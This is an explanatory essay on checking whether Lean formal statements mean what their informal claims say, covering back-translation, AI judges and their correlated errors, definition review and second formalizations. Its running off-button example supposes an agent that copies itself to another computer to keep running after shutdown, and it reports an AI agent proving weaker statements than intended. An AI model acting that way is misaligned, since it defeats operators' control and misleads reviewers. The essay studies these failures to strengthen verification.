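A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Anyone can check a refutation, a proof that the hypotheses conflict, or a disobedient agent that satisfies the statement, and any of these establishes that something is wrong. A removable hypothesis or an extra axiom is weaker evidence, because the statement's author may be able to justify it. A passed test at best rules out one type of error, and a search that finds no counterexample may have been too short.

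Ye and colleagues repaired seven specifications that an AI had refuted. Besides ruling out the old counterexamples, they proved that the reference program satisfies each repaired version. Their first draft of the repair had also been wrong for four of the seven, and the second AI agent had caught the errors. They still reviewed every specification by hand, because a program can satisfy a specification that requires the wrong thing.

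The main error that these tests can't detect is a consistent, non-trivial statement about something other than what the author meant. Suppose Halted means that the agent's main process has stopped, but the real agent can first start a copy of itself on another computer. The statement has satisfiable hypotheses and sensible instances, and it is false of agents that ignore the button. Its proof needs every hypothesis and no unusual axiom, and the comparator finds that it matches the challenge. The statement still permits the agent to keep running on the other computer.

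If the formal model contains only one process, an author who has listed the copying agent among the cases to exclude cannot describe that agent in Lean, and therefore cannot test it. No test fails, so the author discovers the problem only by trying to write the test.

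## Back-translation and AI judges

A formal statement about the wrong thing can pass every test in Lean, so someone has to compare its meaning with the informal claim. People who don't read Lean often use AI for this comparison. One option is back-translation, in which a model translates the formal statement into prose and a person or a second model compares that prose with the claim. The other is an AI judge, a language model that reads the claim and the Lean code side by side and decides whether the code is faithful to the claim.

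### How back-translation works

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) sets out a careful procedure for checking Lean versions of textbook theorems:

1. A model receives the Lean code without the textbook and writes in prose what the code states.
2. A second model receives this prose and the textbook's statement. It decides whether the prose implies the textbook's statement, and whether the textbook's statement implies the prose.
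3. Two yeses earn a score of 3, for faithful. If only the first answer is yes, the Lean statement is stronger than the original and earns a 2, which counts as acceptable. If the prose doesn't imply the original, the score is normally 1.

The first model works without the textbook because otherwise it might describe what the code ought to say.

A score of 2 is acceptable only if someone has proved the Lean statement. The extreme value theorem without "nonempty" is false, but it earns a 2 because it implies the real theorem. The judge's instructions also list missing hypotheses as a reason for a 1, but a statement with fewer hypotheses normally implies the original and should get a 2.

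The off-button claim, with its deadline of five steps, shows the method at its best. Suppose the AI has written:

```
∀ s, Reachable(s) → Pressed(s) → ∃ k, HaltsWithin(s, k)
```

A good back-translation would read, "Whenever the operator presses the button in a reachable state, the agent halts after some number of steps, which may depend on the state." A reader who doesn't know Lean can see that the claim's five-step limit is missing. An agent that takes eight steps to halt fits the back-translation but not the claim, so the score is 1.

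### When the texts match but the meanings differ

Now suppose the theorem looks right but the file defines Reachable(s) to mean that s is the initial state:

```
∀ s, Reachable(s) → Pressed(s) → HaltsWithin(s, 5)
```

A model that sees only this line will write "in every reachable state", so its back-translation matches the claim almost word for word. Supplying the definition may not help, since the model can still write "reachable". It is safer to delete the comments and replace the project's own names with neutral ones, such as P1 for Reachable. The model then has to spell out the definition, and its back-translation begins "If the operator presses the button in the initial state".

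Neutral names don't help when the model repairs the error itself. Take the earlier version that subtracts natural numbers, with the button press at step p:

```
∃ h, Halted at step h ∧ 0 ≤ h − p ∧ h − p ≤ 5
```

A model could easily translate this as "the agent halts at or after the press, and at most five steps later", because that is what people normally mean by such a formula. But Lean rounds negative differences up to 0, so the code also accepts a halt before the press. The back-translation therefore states the claim correctly but misdescribes the code.

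Ordinary translation has the same problem. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on multilingual manuals for farm machinery, reviews the evidence. In early work, a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" was back-translated into perfect English. In a study of 52 users, back-translation made people more confident in their translations without making the translations better. In another study, back-translation did help physicians, catching a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did. A reader who doesn't know Lean is in much the same position as someone who can't read the language they are translating into.

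### From readable text to quality control

Translating formal mathematics into prose was at first a way to make it readable. A second purpose was to produce pairs of formal and informal texts for training. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) calls such translation informalization and reports a test of OpenAI's Codex on 38 theorems, lemmas and definitions from Isabelle, another proof assistant. Codex was better at this than at translating advanced mathematics into Isabelle. In one of its major errors, it left out the central limit theorem's assumption that the variables have identical distributions. In a faithfulness check, that error would have made a correct formal statement look wrong.

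By 2025, back-translation was also used to filter formal statements. *FMC* (2025) describes a collection of competition problems. Once a Lean statement compiles, the model DeepSeek-R1 translates it back into prose, and the pipeline checks the translation against the original problem.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds a third translation. A model formalizes the back-translated prose, and software checks whether the result is equivalent to the first formal version. If it isn't, an AI judge examines all four texts to find the faulty translation. This can catch the subtraction error that the back-translation repaired in the prose but not in the code. The prose "at or after the press, and at most five steps later" could become p ≤ h ∧ h ≤ p + 5, which is not equivalent to the faulty code. The third translation doesn't help with Reachable if it uses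 the same faulty definition.

AI judges now also work inside larger systems. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use one to find the first mistake in a written proof. Their system translates individual steps into Lean, but a Lean result counts as evidence only if the translation scores high enough for faithfulness:

```
score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning
```

Each part lies between 0 and 1. A translation with premises rated 1, a conclusion rated 0.25 and an overall rating of 0.8 scores 0.4. With GPT-5.4, the system found the first mistake, or correctly reported none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad proofs, compared with 72.3% when the same model read the proofs directly.

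Developers have also begun to reward models in training for formal statements that keep the intended meaning. In *AIProver*, an unfinished proof of the right statement earns a reward of 0.50, while a complete proof of a statement with the wrong meaning earns 0.30. The paper cites ShadowBench, a test on research-level mathematics, in which the best agent's code compiled for 61.8% of statements but had the right meaning for only 11.2%.

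### Judging phrase by phrase

A bare verdict of "faithful" gives a reader nothing to check. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) ask the judge to link each phrase of the informal text to the Lean code that expresses it, and to label every link faithful or unfaithful. If no code expresses a phrase, the judge links it to nothing. The whole statement counts as unfaithful if any link is unfaithful.

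The judge also receives the surrounding text, which can be necessary for recognizing an error. For example, one textbook exercise mentions a vector space V without specifying its scalars, but the author says earlier in the book that they may be real or complex numbers. The Lean version in ProofNet allows only complex numbers, an error that nobody could recognize from the exercise alone.

The FaithAlign benchmark has 460 items and 4,982 links. Four experts in Lean and mathematics set the labels in about eight person-months of work, and a second expert reviewed every item. The experts judged 296 of the items unfaithful.

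GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. In items with exactly two defects, it found only one of them 68% of the time. A statement may therefore still be wrong after someone fixes the reported defect, so the judge should read the repaired version afresh.

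The models never linked most of the defects they missed to anything. They did worst on supporting definitions. When such a definition conflicted with the informal statement or had no counterpart in the text, the eight models together failed to link 94.1% of the defects. This is a problem for alignment claims, where the faulty line is often a supporting definition, such as that of Reachable.

Feng and colleagues also tested what happens when the informal text leaves the meaning open. They paired each of 85 Lean statements with two contexts, one that makes it faithful and one that makes it unfaithful. Astra rejected 3.1% of the faithful versions and accepted none of the unfaithful ones when it was given the context. Without the context, the right answer was "undecidable", which Astra gave only 28.2% of the time.

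One of these statements is Euclid's theorem about the angles of an isosceles triangle. The Lean version also covers equilateral triangles. It matches the modern definition of "isosceles" but not Euclid's, which excludes them. Astra judged both versions correctly when told the definition. When not told, it answered "faithful" three times out of three. (Under Euclid's definition the Lean theorem is stronger than the original and still true, so for many purposes the difference is harmless.)

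If the designers haven't settled whether a halted agent may restart, the judge will probably choose a reading without telling them.

### Checking each statement against its source

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, split the evaluation into several narrow checks. One tests whether every symbol stands for something in the source or the library. Another tests whether every claim in the source appears in the code. A third, the statement judge, tests whether each formal statement means the same as its source sentence and whether a source sentence supports each premise. An added hypothesis such as Compliant(s) should fail this check because no source sentence supports it.

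GPT-5.4-mini ran these checks, and each verdict was the majority of three answers. Human annotators labeled 25 drafts from each of four datasets without seeing the verdicts. On miniF2F, the statement judge accepted 9.8% of the wrong statements and rejected 5.3% of the right ones. On ProofNet, it accepted 73.3% of the wrong statements and rejected 0.6% of the right ones.

Even so, its verdicts on ProofNet agreed with the annotators' 90.5% of the time. The published rates imply that only about 12% of the ProofNet drafts were wrong, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed about 88% of the time. A judge can therefore have high accuracy while catching few errors. The 73.3% is uncertain because it is based on 13 wrong drafts. The judge caught about half of them, and the difference between that and 73.3% comes from a correction for how Xu and colleagues chose the sample.

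In a dataset of everyday reasoning, an AI revising a formalization added the premise that a certain x is human. The source didn't state this, but it was plausible, and the judge accepted it. A judge could likewise accept an added premise that the hardware works or that the operator is honest.

An extra judge can even make results worse. In these systems, the AI revises its translation until every judge accepts it. If a judge wrongly rejects a correct translation, the AI revises that too, and a later, wrong version may pass. Suppose a loop ends with a correct translation for a share c of claims and a wrong one for a share w. A new judge rejects a share f of those correct translations and misses a share m of the wrong ones. If the sequence of drafts stays the same, Xu and colleagues prove that:

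```
m·w ≤ new share of wrong results ≤ w + f·c
```

With c = 80%, w = 10%, f = 5% and m = 20%, the new share of wrong results lies between 2% and 14%.

Their own loop also keeps any revision that brings the code closer to being accepted by Lean, whatever the judges report. On the two mathematics datasets, they traced five cases in which a revision made a faithful formal statement less faithful. In two of these, the loop kept the revision even though a judge had flagged a problem.

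### Certifying that two statements are equivalent

Mohammad and Sheikh try to replace the judge's opinion with proofs. They treat two statements as having the same meaning if they have the same consequences and follow from the same assumptions. A model proposes test statements, some that should follow from the informal claim and some that should not. Another model translates them into Lean, and a prover tries for up to 30 seconds to derive each one from the formal statement. To make the tests more discriminating, the system first introduces a typical error into the claim, such as swapped quantifiers, and then prompts for tests that distinguish the two versions.

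The comparison used statement pairs in which fixed rules had introduced the errors, so the labels also came from those rules. With each method adjusted to reject 3% of the faithful statements, back-translation caught 58.9% of the wrong ones, an AI judge caught 63.3%, and the new method caught 89.6%. Errors in number types were the hardest to detect, and the three methods caught 40%, 42% and 66% of them, respectively.

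For a further 384 pairs, an AI wrote the Lean and two experts set the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.81 with each other. The new method scored 0.77 with the experts, and the AI judge scored 0.58.

These are good results, but the method doesn't certify equivalence in any useful sense. In ordinary logic, "F implies P" holds whenever P is true. The extreme value theorem and its worthless version with swapped quantifiers are both provable, so each implies the other, and the paper's definition of faithfulness counts the worthless version as faithful. The method can tell them apart only because the prover has limited time, so a stronger prover would make the test worse. In 30 seconds, the prover may derive a consequence from the real theorem but not from the swapped one.

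Stating the claim for an arbitrary agent avoids this difficulty. "Every agent that eventually halts does so within five steps" is false, so no prover, however long it runs, can derive the five-step deadline from eventual halting.

One of the paper's own examples is a false acceptance. The informal theorem says that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if it sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same element. The Lean version was about monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. The method accepted it, and the paper treats the difference as a matter of convention. But the theorem is false for monoids. For example, the map that sends each pair (a, b) of natural numbers to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

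### Judging whole projects

The main theorem of a large project may tell a judge almost nothing. In one of OpenAI's published projects it reads, apart from a technical parameter:

```
theorem main : MainStatement
```

The meaning of a formal statement lies in definitions scattered over many files. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collects every definition and type that the statement depends on, but leaves out the proofs and does not trace definitions into Mathlib. An AI judge then uses the definitions to work out what the statement says and compares that with the claim. The judge must quote the passages that support its verdict, and a program checks that the quotations are real.

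The paper behind this project claims that a certain kind of two-dimensional geometric complex exists. The tool reduced 4,550 declarations to 24, none of which requires the complex to be two-dimensional, so the Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes on the project. But when Shen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to all the files without guidance, it concentrated on details of the proof and reported that the theorem matched the claim.

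One case doesn't establish that the shorter list makes judges more accurate. Shen and colleagues reviewed 201 results from 173 OpenAI projects and built a benchmark of 501 tasks, but AI models assigned its provisional labels, so no error rates are available yet. For 200 of the tasks, on Fermat's Last Theorem, the informal description comes from documentation generated from the Lean code, so a match only confirms that the documentation describes the code, as with any back-translation.

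The following table gives the measured error rates of the other checks.

| Check | Who set the labels | Wrong statements accepted | Faithful statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation (Mohammad and Sheikh) | rules that introduced the errors | 41.1% | 3.0% |
| AI judge (same test) | same rules | 36.7% | 3.0% |
| Test statements and a prover (same test) | same rules | 10.4% | 3.0% |
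| GPT-6 Astra with context, 85 statements (Feng and colleagues) | four experts | 0% | 3.1% |
| Statement judge on miniF2F (Xu and colleagues) | human annotators | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Statement judge on ProofNet (same study) | human annotators | 73.3% | 0.6% |

The rows come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They also don't give the chance that an accepted statement is wrong, which depends partly on how often the translator makes mistakes. If the AI judge in the second row checks 1,000 statements and 200 are wrong, it accepts 73 of the wrong ones and 776 of the faithful ones, so about 9% of the statements it accepts are wrong. If only 20 are wrong, less than 1% of the statements it accepts are wrong, but about 70% of those it rejects are faithful.

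### Whether a second judge adds evidence

Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of wrong statements, and a statement passes only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the wrong statements. If they make the same mistakes, both miss 10%, and the second judge adds nothing. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical:

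```
share that both miss = 0.01 + 0.09·ρ
```

The measurements of ρ between different models come from tasks other than Lean. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average of 0.206 among ten judges that compared pairs of AI answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.391 among nine judges. These figures cover all errors, including false rejections. If they also held for misses on Lean statements, the two judges would both miss 2.9% or 4.5% of the wrong statements, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

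Each extra judge adds even less in a larger panel. A panel of n judges with average correlation ρ provides about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The ten judges count as 3.5 independent judges, and the nine count as 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. With independent judges, the expected number of such items would be less than one.

Using different models helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in a random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But no change of model family, prompt style or seed removed the shared errors. Zhang and colleagues require two judges from different families to agree. The second judge probably helps, but less than multiplying their error rates suggests.

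Evidence from Lean suggests that asking the same model again is a poor substitute for an independent check. Xu and colleagues' judge for missing claims also missed 92% of the unfaithful translations that their statement judge missed, partly because the two judges are designed to look for different errors. On FaithAlign, a model's three attempts all missed the same 64% of defects, on average.

A second judge also costs something. If each rejects 3% of faithful statements, the pair rejects between 3% and 6%.

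AI judges of the same Lean code may make the same mistakes. A misleading name can fool all of them, and they may all read an ambiguous claim in the most common way. A second check is more useful if it works differently, for example by replacing the names in the code with neutral ones before back-translating it, or by searching for a counterexample in Lean.

Reviewers can also measure how much the judges' misses overlap on their own claim. They write, for example, 20 wrong versions of the formal statement, mix them with correct ones, and give them all to each judge separately. If every judge misses the same two wrong versions and catches the rest, using several judges catches no more errors than using one. Twenty versions are too few for a precise rate, and the result may be too favorable because reviewers can plant only the errors they have thought of.

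## Reading the definitions and writing the statement a second time

AI judges do worst on supporting definitions, and an alignment theorem usually needs many new ones, so someone who knows Lean has to read them. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, an essay from the late 1990s, Robert Pollack asked how a stranger's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could give anyone grounds to believe the theorem. Pollack wrote that a simple independent checker can settle whether the file contains a valid formal proof, but each reader has to judge whether the formal theorem means what its author claims. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results checked in Lean but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority.

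### What a reviewer has to read

The reviewer reads the statement and every definition it depends on, down to Mathlib. The reviewer can skip the proof, however long it is.

Lean Atlas, the tool by Yanahama and Sannai, compiles this reading list automatically. Every item in a Lean project has a type and a value. A theorem's type is its statement, and its value is its proof. For a definition such as Reachable, the type only shows that it applies to states, and the value determines which states count as reachable. The tool starts at the main theorem and follows the references in theorem statements and in the types and values of definitions, but ignores those in proofs. It also lists every axiom in the project. If everything on the list and in Mathlib is correct, the main theorem has the intended meaning.

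The saving depends on how much of the project consists of definitions:

| Main theorem | Items it depends on | Items to read |
|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| Wick's theorem, from quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |
| a lemma about a digital signature scheme | 25 | 18 |

On average, the tool removed 99% of the items for a project on the prime number theorem, but only 27% for the signature scheme. Alignment projects are probably closer to the signature scheme, since they have to define the agent, its environment and the property. Yanahama and Sannai counted items but did not measure how long people take to read them.

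The list stops at Mathlib because nobody could reread the whole library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that it has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. Trusting Mathlib is reasonable, but the reviewer still has to look up what each Mathlib definition the statement uses means, because names can be misleading, as with Partition.

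An author can keep the list short by using Mathlib's definitions wherever possible. Problems for lean-eval, a benchmark hosted by Lean, should need at most about a page of setup beyond Mathlib. A page is a good target for an alignment claim too, although Mathlib has no definition of an agent.

### Buzzard's four questions

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard responded in November with the Xena post that contains the miswritten Fermat statement, and proposed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies them to the Lean files behind its own website. In brief, they are:

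1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

A computer can answer the last three questions, though it may need to be a powerful one. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

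Artificial Wasteland has 26 Lean files, and six kernels accepted all of them. The newest Lean release broke two files and changed the list of axioms for eight theorems. In the example the site explains, a one-line theorem about even numbers gained a standard axiom because Lean now finds a different proof of a fact the theorem relies on, and the theorem still means the same. But thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, which no kernel could have detected. The site has since corrected them.

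Papers in major research can also claim more than their code states. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code. For around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

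OpenAI's work on four-dimensional spheres is a more recent case. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is, roughly, that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but the accompanying papers also claim infinitely many, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

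A reviewer can find this kind of mismatch by reading the main statement alone. Checking the definitions it uses can take far longer. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not counting a proof of the conjecture.

Axiom Math's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, announced in October 2026, is larger still. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The statement's file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. If the definition of even one family accidentally admitted every group, it would be trivially true that every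 finite simple group is on the list.

Buzzard complains that nobody has yet run his tests on many of OpenAI's results, though he has no reason to think those results will fail.

### What expert review finds

Ilin and Nugent (2026) give a detailed account of expert review in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*. They had Claude Code prove Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which says that certain algebraic invariants of a space are zero above the space's dimension. They wrote the Lean statement themselves, in five lines, using only definitions from Mathlib. This kept the agent from inventing a definition that would make the theorem trivially true.

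The agent finished in nine working days and produced about 5,000 lines. One of the two authors, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code. AI agents revised it in response, and the same expert reviewed it again.

The agent wrote 62 definitions of its own, and the expert considered only one of them well made. The expert was judging whether other people could reuse the code, so this is not an error rate for faithfulness. Many of the definitions were needlessly specific or duplicated something in Mathlib. None of the 62 could change the meaning of the main theorem, because its statement doesn't use them.

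However, some of the faults would matter more in a statement. One definition had a long name that mentioned cohomology and filtered colimits, but it only repeated a Mathlib definition that had nothing to do with either. In other places the agent set out to prove x = y but proved only "if x = 0, then y = 0" because the rest of the proof needed no more. That shortcut is reasonable in a lemma, but in the main theorem of an alignment paper it would be a weaker claim than the author's.

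The agents made every specific change to theorem statements that the expert requested, but they found almost no similar problems on their own, and their definitions did not noticeably improve. A general request to improve the definitions is therefore unlikely to work, so a reviewer who finds a bad definition should say exactly what is wrong with it and read the replacement.

The study covered one project and one reviewer, so it can't show how often experts disagree or what they miss. Other evidence partly answers these questions. The two experts in Mohammad and Sheikh's test mostly agreed, but AI audits of the Annals of Mathematics dataset and the Vero benchmark found errors that human reviewers had missed. The audits probably missed errors too.

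### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

A dispute from August 2026 shows why it matters which lines a reviewer reads. A group is an algebraic structure that describes symmetries. Every group has a von Neumann algebra, which is an algebra of operators built from the group, and different groups can have the same one. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if both groups satisfy two conditions. The first, called ICC, is that the group is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), restricts how the group can act on Hilbert spaces.

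On August 1, OpenAI published a counterexample with 37,000 lines of Lean code. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, describes the counterexample as an infinite family of groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra, although no two are isomorphic. It records the conjecture as disproved.

J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas soon published a paper that calls the disproof invalid. In the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Nielsen reports two independent failures, each formalized in Lean without placeholders, and concludes that the conjecture remains open. A Chinese news article by 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关*, gives more of the argument. Nielsen holds that one of OpenAI's groups satisfies neither condition, and offers three possible reasons why Lean accepted the proof anyway:

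- The code's definition of property (T) differs from Kazhdan's.
- The proof covers only part of the group, but the code credits the whole group with the property.
- The group in the code is not the one in OpenAI's written description.

Lean cannot prove both that a group has property (T) and that the same group lacks it, unless the kernel is unsound. If both sides' code compiles, they must be using different groups or different definitions.

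The three explanations have different consequences. Suppose OpenAI's main theorem states outright that two non-isomorphic groups satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra. The kernel would then have rejected a proof that covered only part of a group. A mismatch with the written description would be a fault in the description, of the kind Bastounis and colleagues warn about, and the counterexample would still hold. Only a wrong definition, of property (T) or of another term in the statement, would undermine the disproof.

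Nielsen traced the construction through all 37,000 lines. According to 梦晨, he found that the lemmas behind the ICC condition concern a transformed version of the group, and that whether they cover every element depends on how the code joins two parts of the construction. But this concerns the proof, which the kernel has checked. A stronger objection would be a short Lean proof that OpenAI's definition of property (T) holds for a group known to lack it, such as the integers. In the objection as reported, a faulty definition is only a possibility, so there is little reason to doubt the disproof on that basis.

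### How a second formalization works

Names and comments in an AI's definitions can easily mislead a reviewer. One remedy is for a second person to formalize the claim without seeing the AI's version. This person receives the informal claim and the author's lists of readings, cases and consequences, and writes both the statement and its definitions. A prover then tries to derive each statement from the other in Lean.

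For the off-button claim with a limit of five steps, the two versions might look like this, where r(p) is the state at step p of a run r:

```
AI's version:        ∀ s, Reachable(s) → Pressed(s) → HaltsWithin(s, 5)
reviewer's version:  for every run r from the initial state, and every p,
                     Pressed(r(p)) → ∃ h, p ≤ h ∧ h ≤ p + 5 ∧ Halted(r(h))
```

The two versions are equivalent, even though the reviewer's doesn't mention reachability. Suppose the AI's version holds, and take a run from the initial state with a press at step p. The state r(p) is reachable, so the agent halts within the next five steps. Now suppose the reviewer's version holds, and take any run that starts in a reachable state s where the operator presses the button. Some path leads from the initial state to s. Putting that path in front of the run gives a run from the initial state, so the agent halts within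 five steps of the press.

The comparison has to cover every possible agent, because two true statements about one fixed agent trivially imply each other. It can come out in four ways:

| Result for arbitrary agents | What it means for the AI's version |
|---|---|
| each version implies the other | it has the same meaning as the reviewer's |
| only the reviewer's implies the AI's | it is weaker, and proving it leaves the reviewer's version open |
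| only the AI's implies the reviewer's | it is stronger, and proving it proves the reviewer's version too |
| neither implies the other | it is about something else |

To show that an implication fails, the reviewer needs an agent that satisfies one version and violates the other. For example, suppose the AI has defined Reachable to mean only the initial state. The reviewer's version then implies the AI's, but the converse fails, because an agent that obeys the button only at start-up satisfies the AI's version and violates the reviewer's.

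If the AI has proved its version and that version implies the reviewer's, then the reviewer's version is also a theorem. Anyone relying on the result then needs to read only the reviewer's version and its definitions, which may be much shorter than the AI's. A reviewer could apply this to the classification of finite simple groups by defining each sporadic group through a standard construction different from the AI's and proving in Lean that the two definitions give isomorphic groups. That would be a lot of work, but most of it would be proof, which AI can do.

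### When two versions disagree

Two formal statements can share a name and still differ, as happened with Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Let ν(n) be the largest number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among n points in the plane. One Lean project, Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, proves that for every C > 0 there are arbitrarily large n with

```
ν(n) > n^(1 + C / log log n)
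```

The lean-eval benchmark has a problem whose name also says that the conjecture is false, but it asks for a fixed δ > 0 with

```
ν(n) ≥ n^(1 + δ)
```

As n grows, C / log log n falls towards 0 and eventually drops below δ. The lean-eval version therefore implies the other, provided it too holds for arbitrarily large n. The converse fails. If ν(n) were n^(1 + 1/√(log log n)), it would eventually exceed the bound for every C but fall below the bound for every fixed δ. According to the project's page, its theorem is weaker than lean-eval's and is the literal negation of what Erdős conjectured in 1946. Anyone who says "the conjecture is false" should specify which statement they mean.

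The two statements may disagree even if neither the AI nor the reviewer made a mistake. If the AI's statement allows a halted agent to restart and the reviewer's requires it to stay off, Lean can produce an agent that satisfies only the AI's version, such as one that halts at step 3 and restarts at step 4. Both versions are reasonable translations of "halts", so whoever made the claim has to choose between them.

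The two writers may also model the agent differently. The AI might describe a single process, and the reviewer several computers that can each run a copy of the agent. Lean can't compare the two statements until someone writes a translation T from one kind of model to the other. The comparison then becomes:

```
for every model M of the AI's kind:  AI's version holds for M ↔ reviewer's version holds for T(M)
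```

Somebody has to read T, since a bad translation could make the two versions look equivalent. T may also leave out some of the reviewer's models. For example, an agent that copies itself to another computer before halting has no counterpart in the AI's model, so no T(M) describes it. No test within the AI's own model could express this error, but the reviewer finds it by asking which agents T leaves out. This only works if the reviewer builds a separate model, because reusing the AI's definitions of states and steps would carry over their omissions.

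### Misunderstandings that both writers share

A second formalization misses any error that both writers make. If both assume that the agent runs as a single process, their versions can agree and still permit the copying agent. They may also choose the same reading of an ambiguous sentence, or misunderstand the same Mathlib definition. If the informal claim omits a case that its author cares about, two faithful translations will omit it too.

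Comparing the two statements rarely misses independent mistakes. Even if both writers make a mistake on the same claim, the comparison reveals it unless the two wrong versions happen to be equivalent. Once two people have written the statement, clarifying the wording of the claim therefore helps more than writing a third version.

The second writer's version can also be wrong when the AI's is right. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked seven people with at least a basic knowledge of Lean to formalize the statement and a given proof for each of six problems. They could use AI tools for three of the problems. The tools raised the chance of getting both parts right by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50), but there was one problem that nobody solved, even with AI. The study predates the recent surge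 in coding agents, and it doesn't separate errors in statements from errors in proofs. A second writer would probably benefit from AI help, but using the model that wrote the first version would make shared errors more likely.

Working in a different proof assistant removes one source of shared error. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he credited partly to Claude Fable. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the same day, verified the counterexample in Isabelle, and Lean verifications also appeared that day. Isabelle has its own library, so a quirk in one of Mathlib's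 definitions would not affect the Isabelle version.

Lean cannot prove that a Lean statement is equivalent to an Isabelle one, so a person has to compare them. This is easy for the Jacobian counterexample, because the map is explicit and a reader can compute its Jacobian determinant. An alignment theorem with dozens of new definitions would be much harder to compare across two languages, so a second version in Lean is probably more useful.

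## Whether finding a proof is evidence that the statement is right

Reading definitions and writing a second version both take an expert's time. An accepted proof may provide some evidence that the statement is right without this extra work, because a false statement has no proof and many translation errors make a statement false. Buzzard writes on Xena that Axiom Math's proof is by far the strongest evidence for its Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups.

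If the AI had mistakenly defined some other group as the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the theorem's list of finite simple groups. The theorem would then be false, so it could not be proved. The theorem could still be proved if a definition let in extra groups, but a proof of the converse, that every group on the list is finite and simple, would rule out most mistakes of that kind.

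Buzzard had reacted differently a year earlier, when Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, he wanted someone to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy" and remarked that the proof was very short. The two reactions are consistent, because mathematicians already had a proof of the classification for the AI to follow, while nobody had published one for Problem 124. A prover that attempts many hard problems is most likely to succeed on those that a mistake in the formal statement has made easy.

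### How often a proved statement is wrong

Let m be the share of statements that are misformalized, s the chance that an AI proves a misformalized statement, and t the chance that it proves a faithful one. Then:

```
share of proved statements that are misformalized = m·s / (m·s + (1 − m)·t)
```

Suppose 5% of statements are wrong (m), and the AI proves 50% of the wrong ones (s) and 2% of the faithful ones (t). Out of 10,000 statements, 500 are wrong, and the AI proves 250 of those. It also proves 190 of the 9,500 faithful ones. So 250 of the 440 proved statements, or about 57%, are wrong. With m = 1% the figure is 20%, and with m = 20% it is 86%. Whatever m is, a proof should lower a reader's confidence in the statement if s is larger than t, and raise it if s is smaller.

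A t of 2% is realistic for hard open problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's agent AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems, and the agent solved nine (2.5%). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 of the most interesting open Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%.

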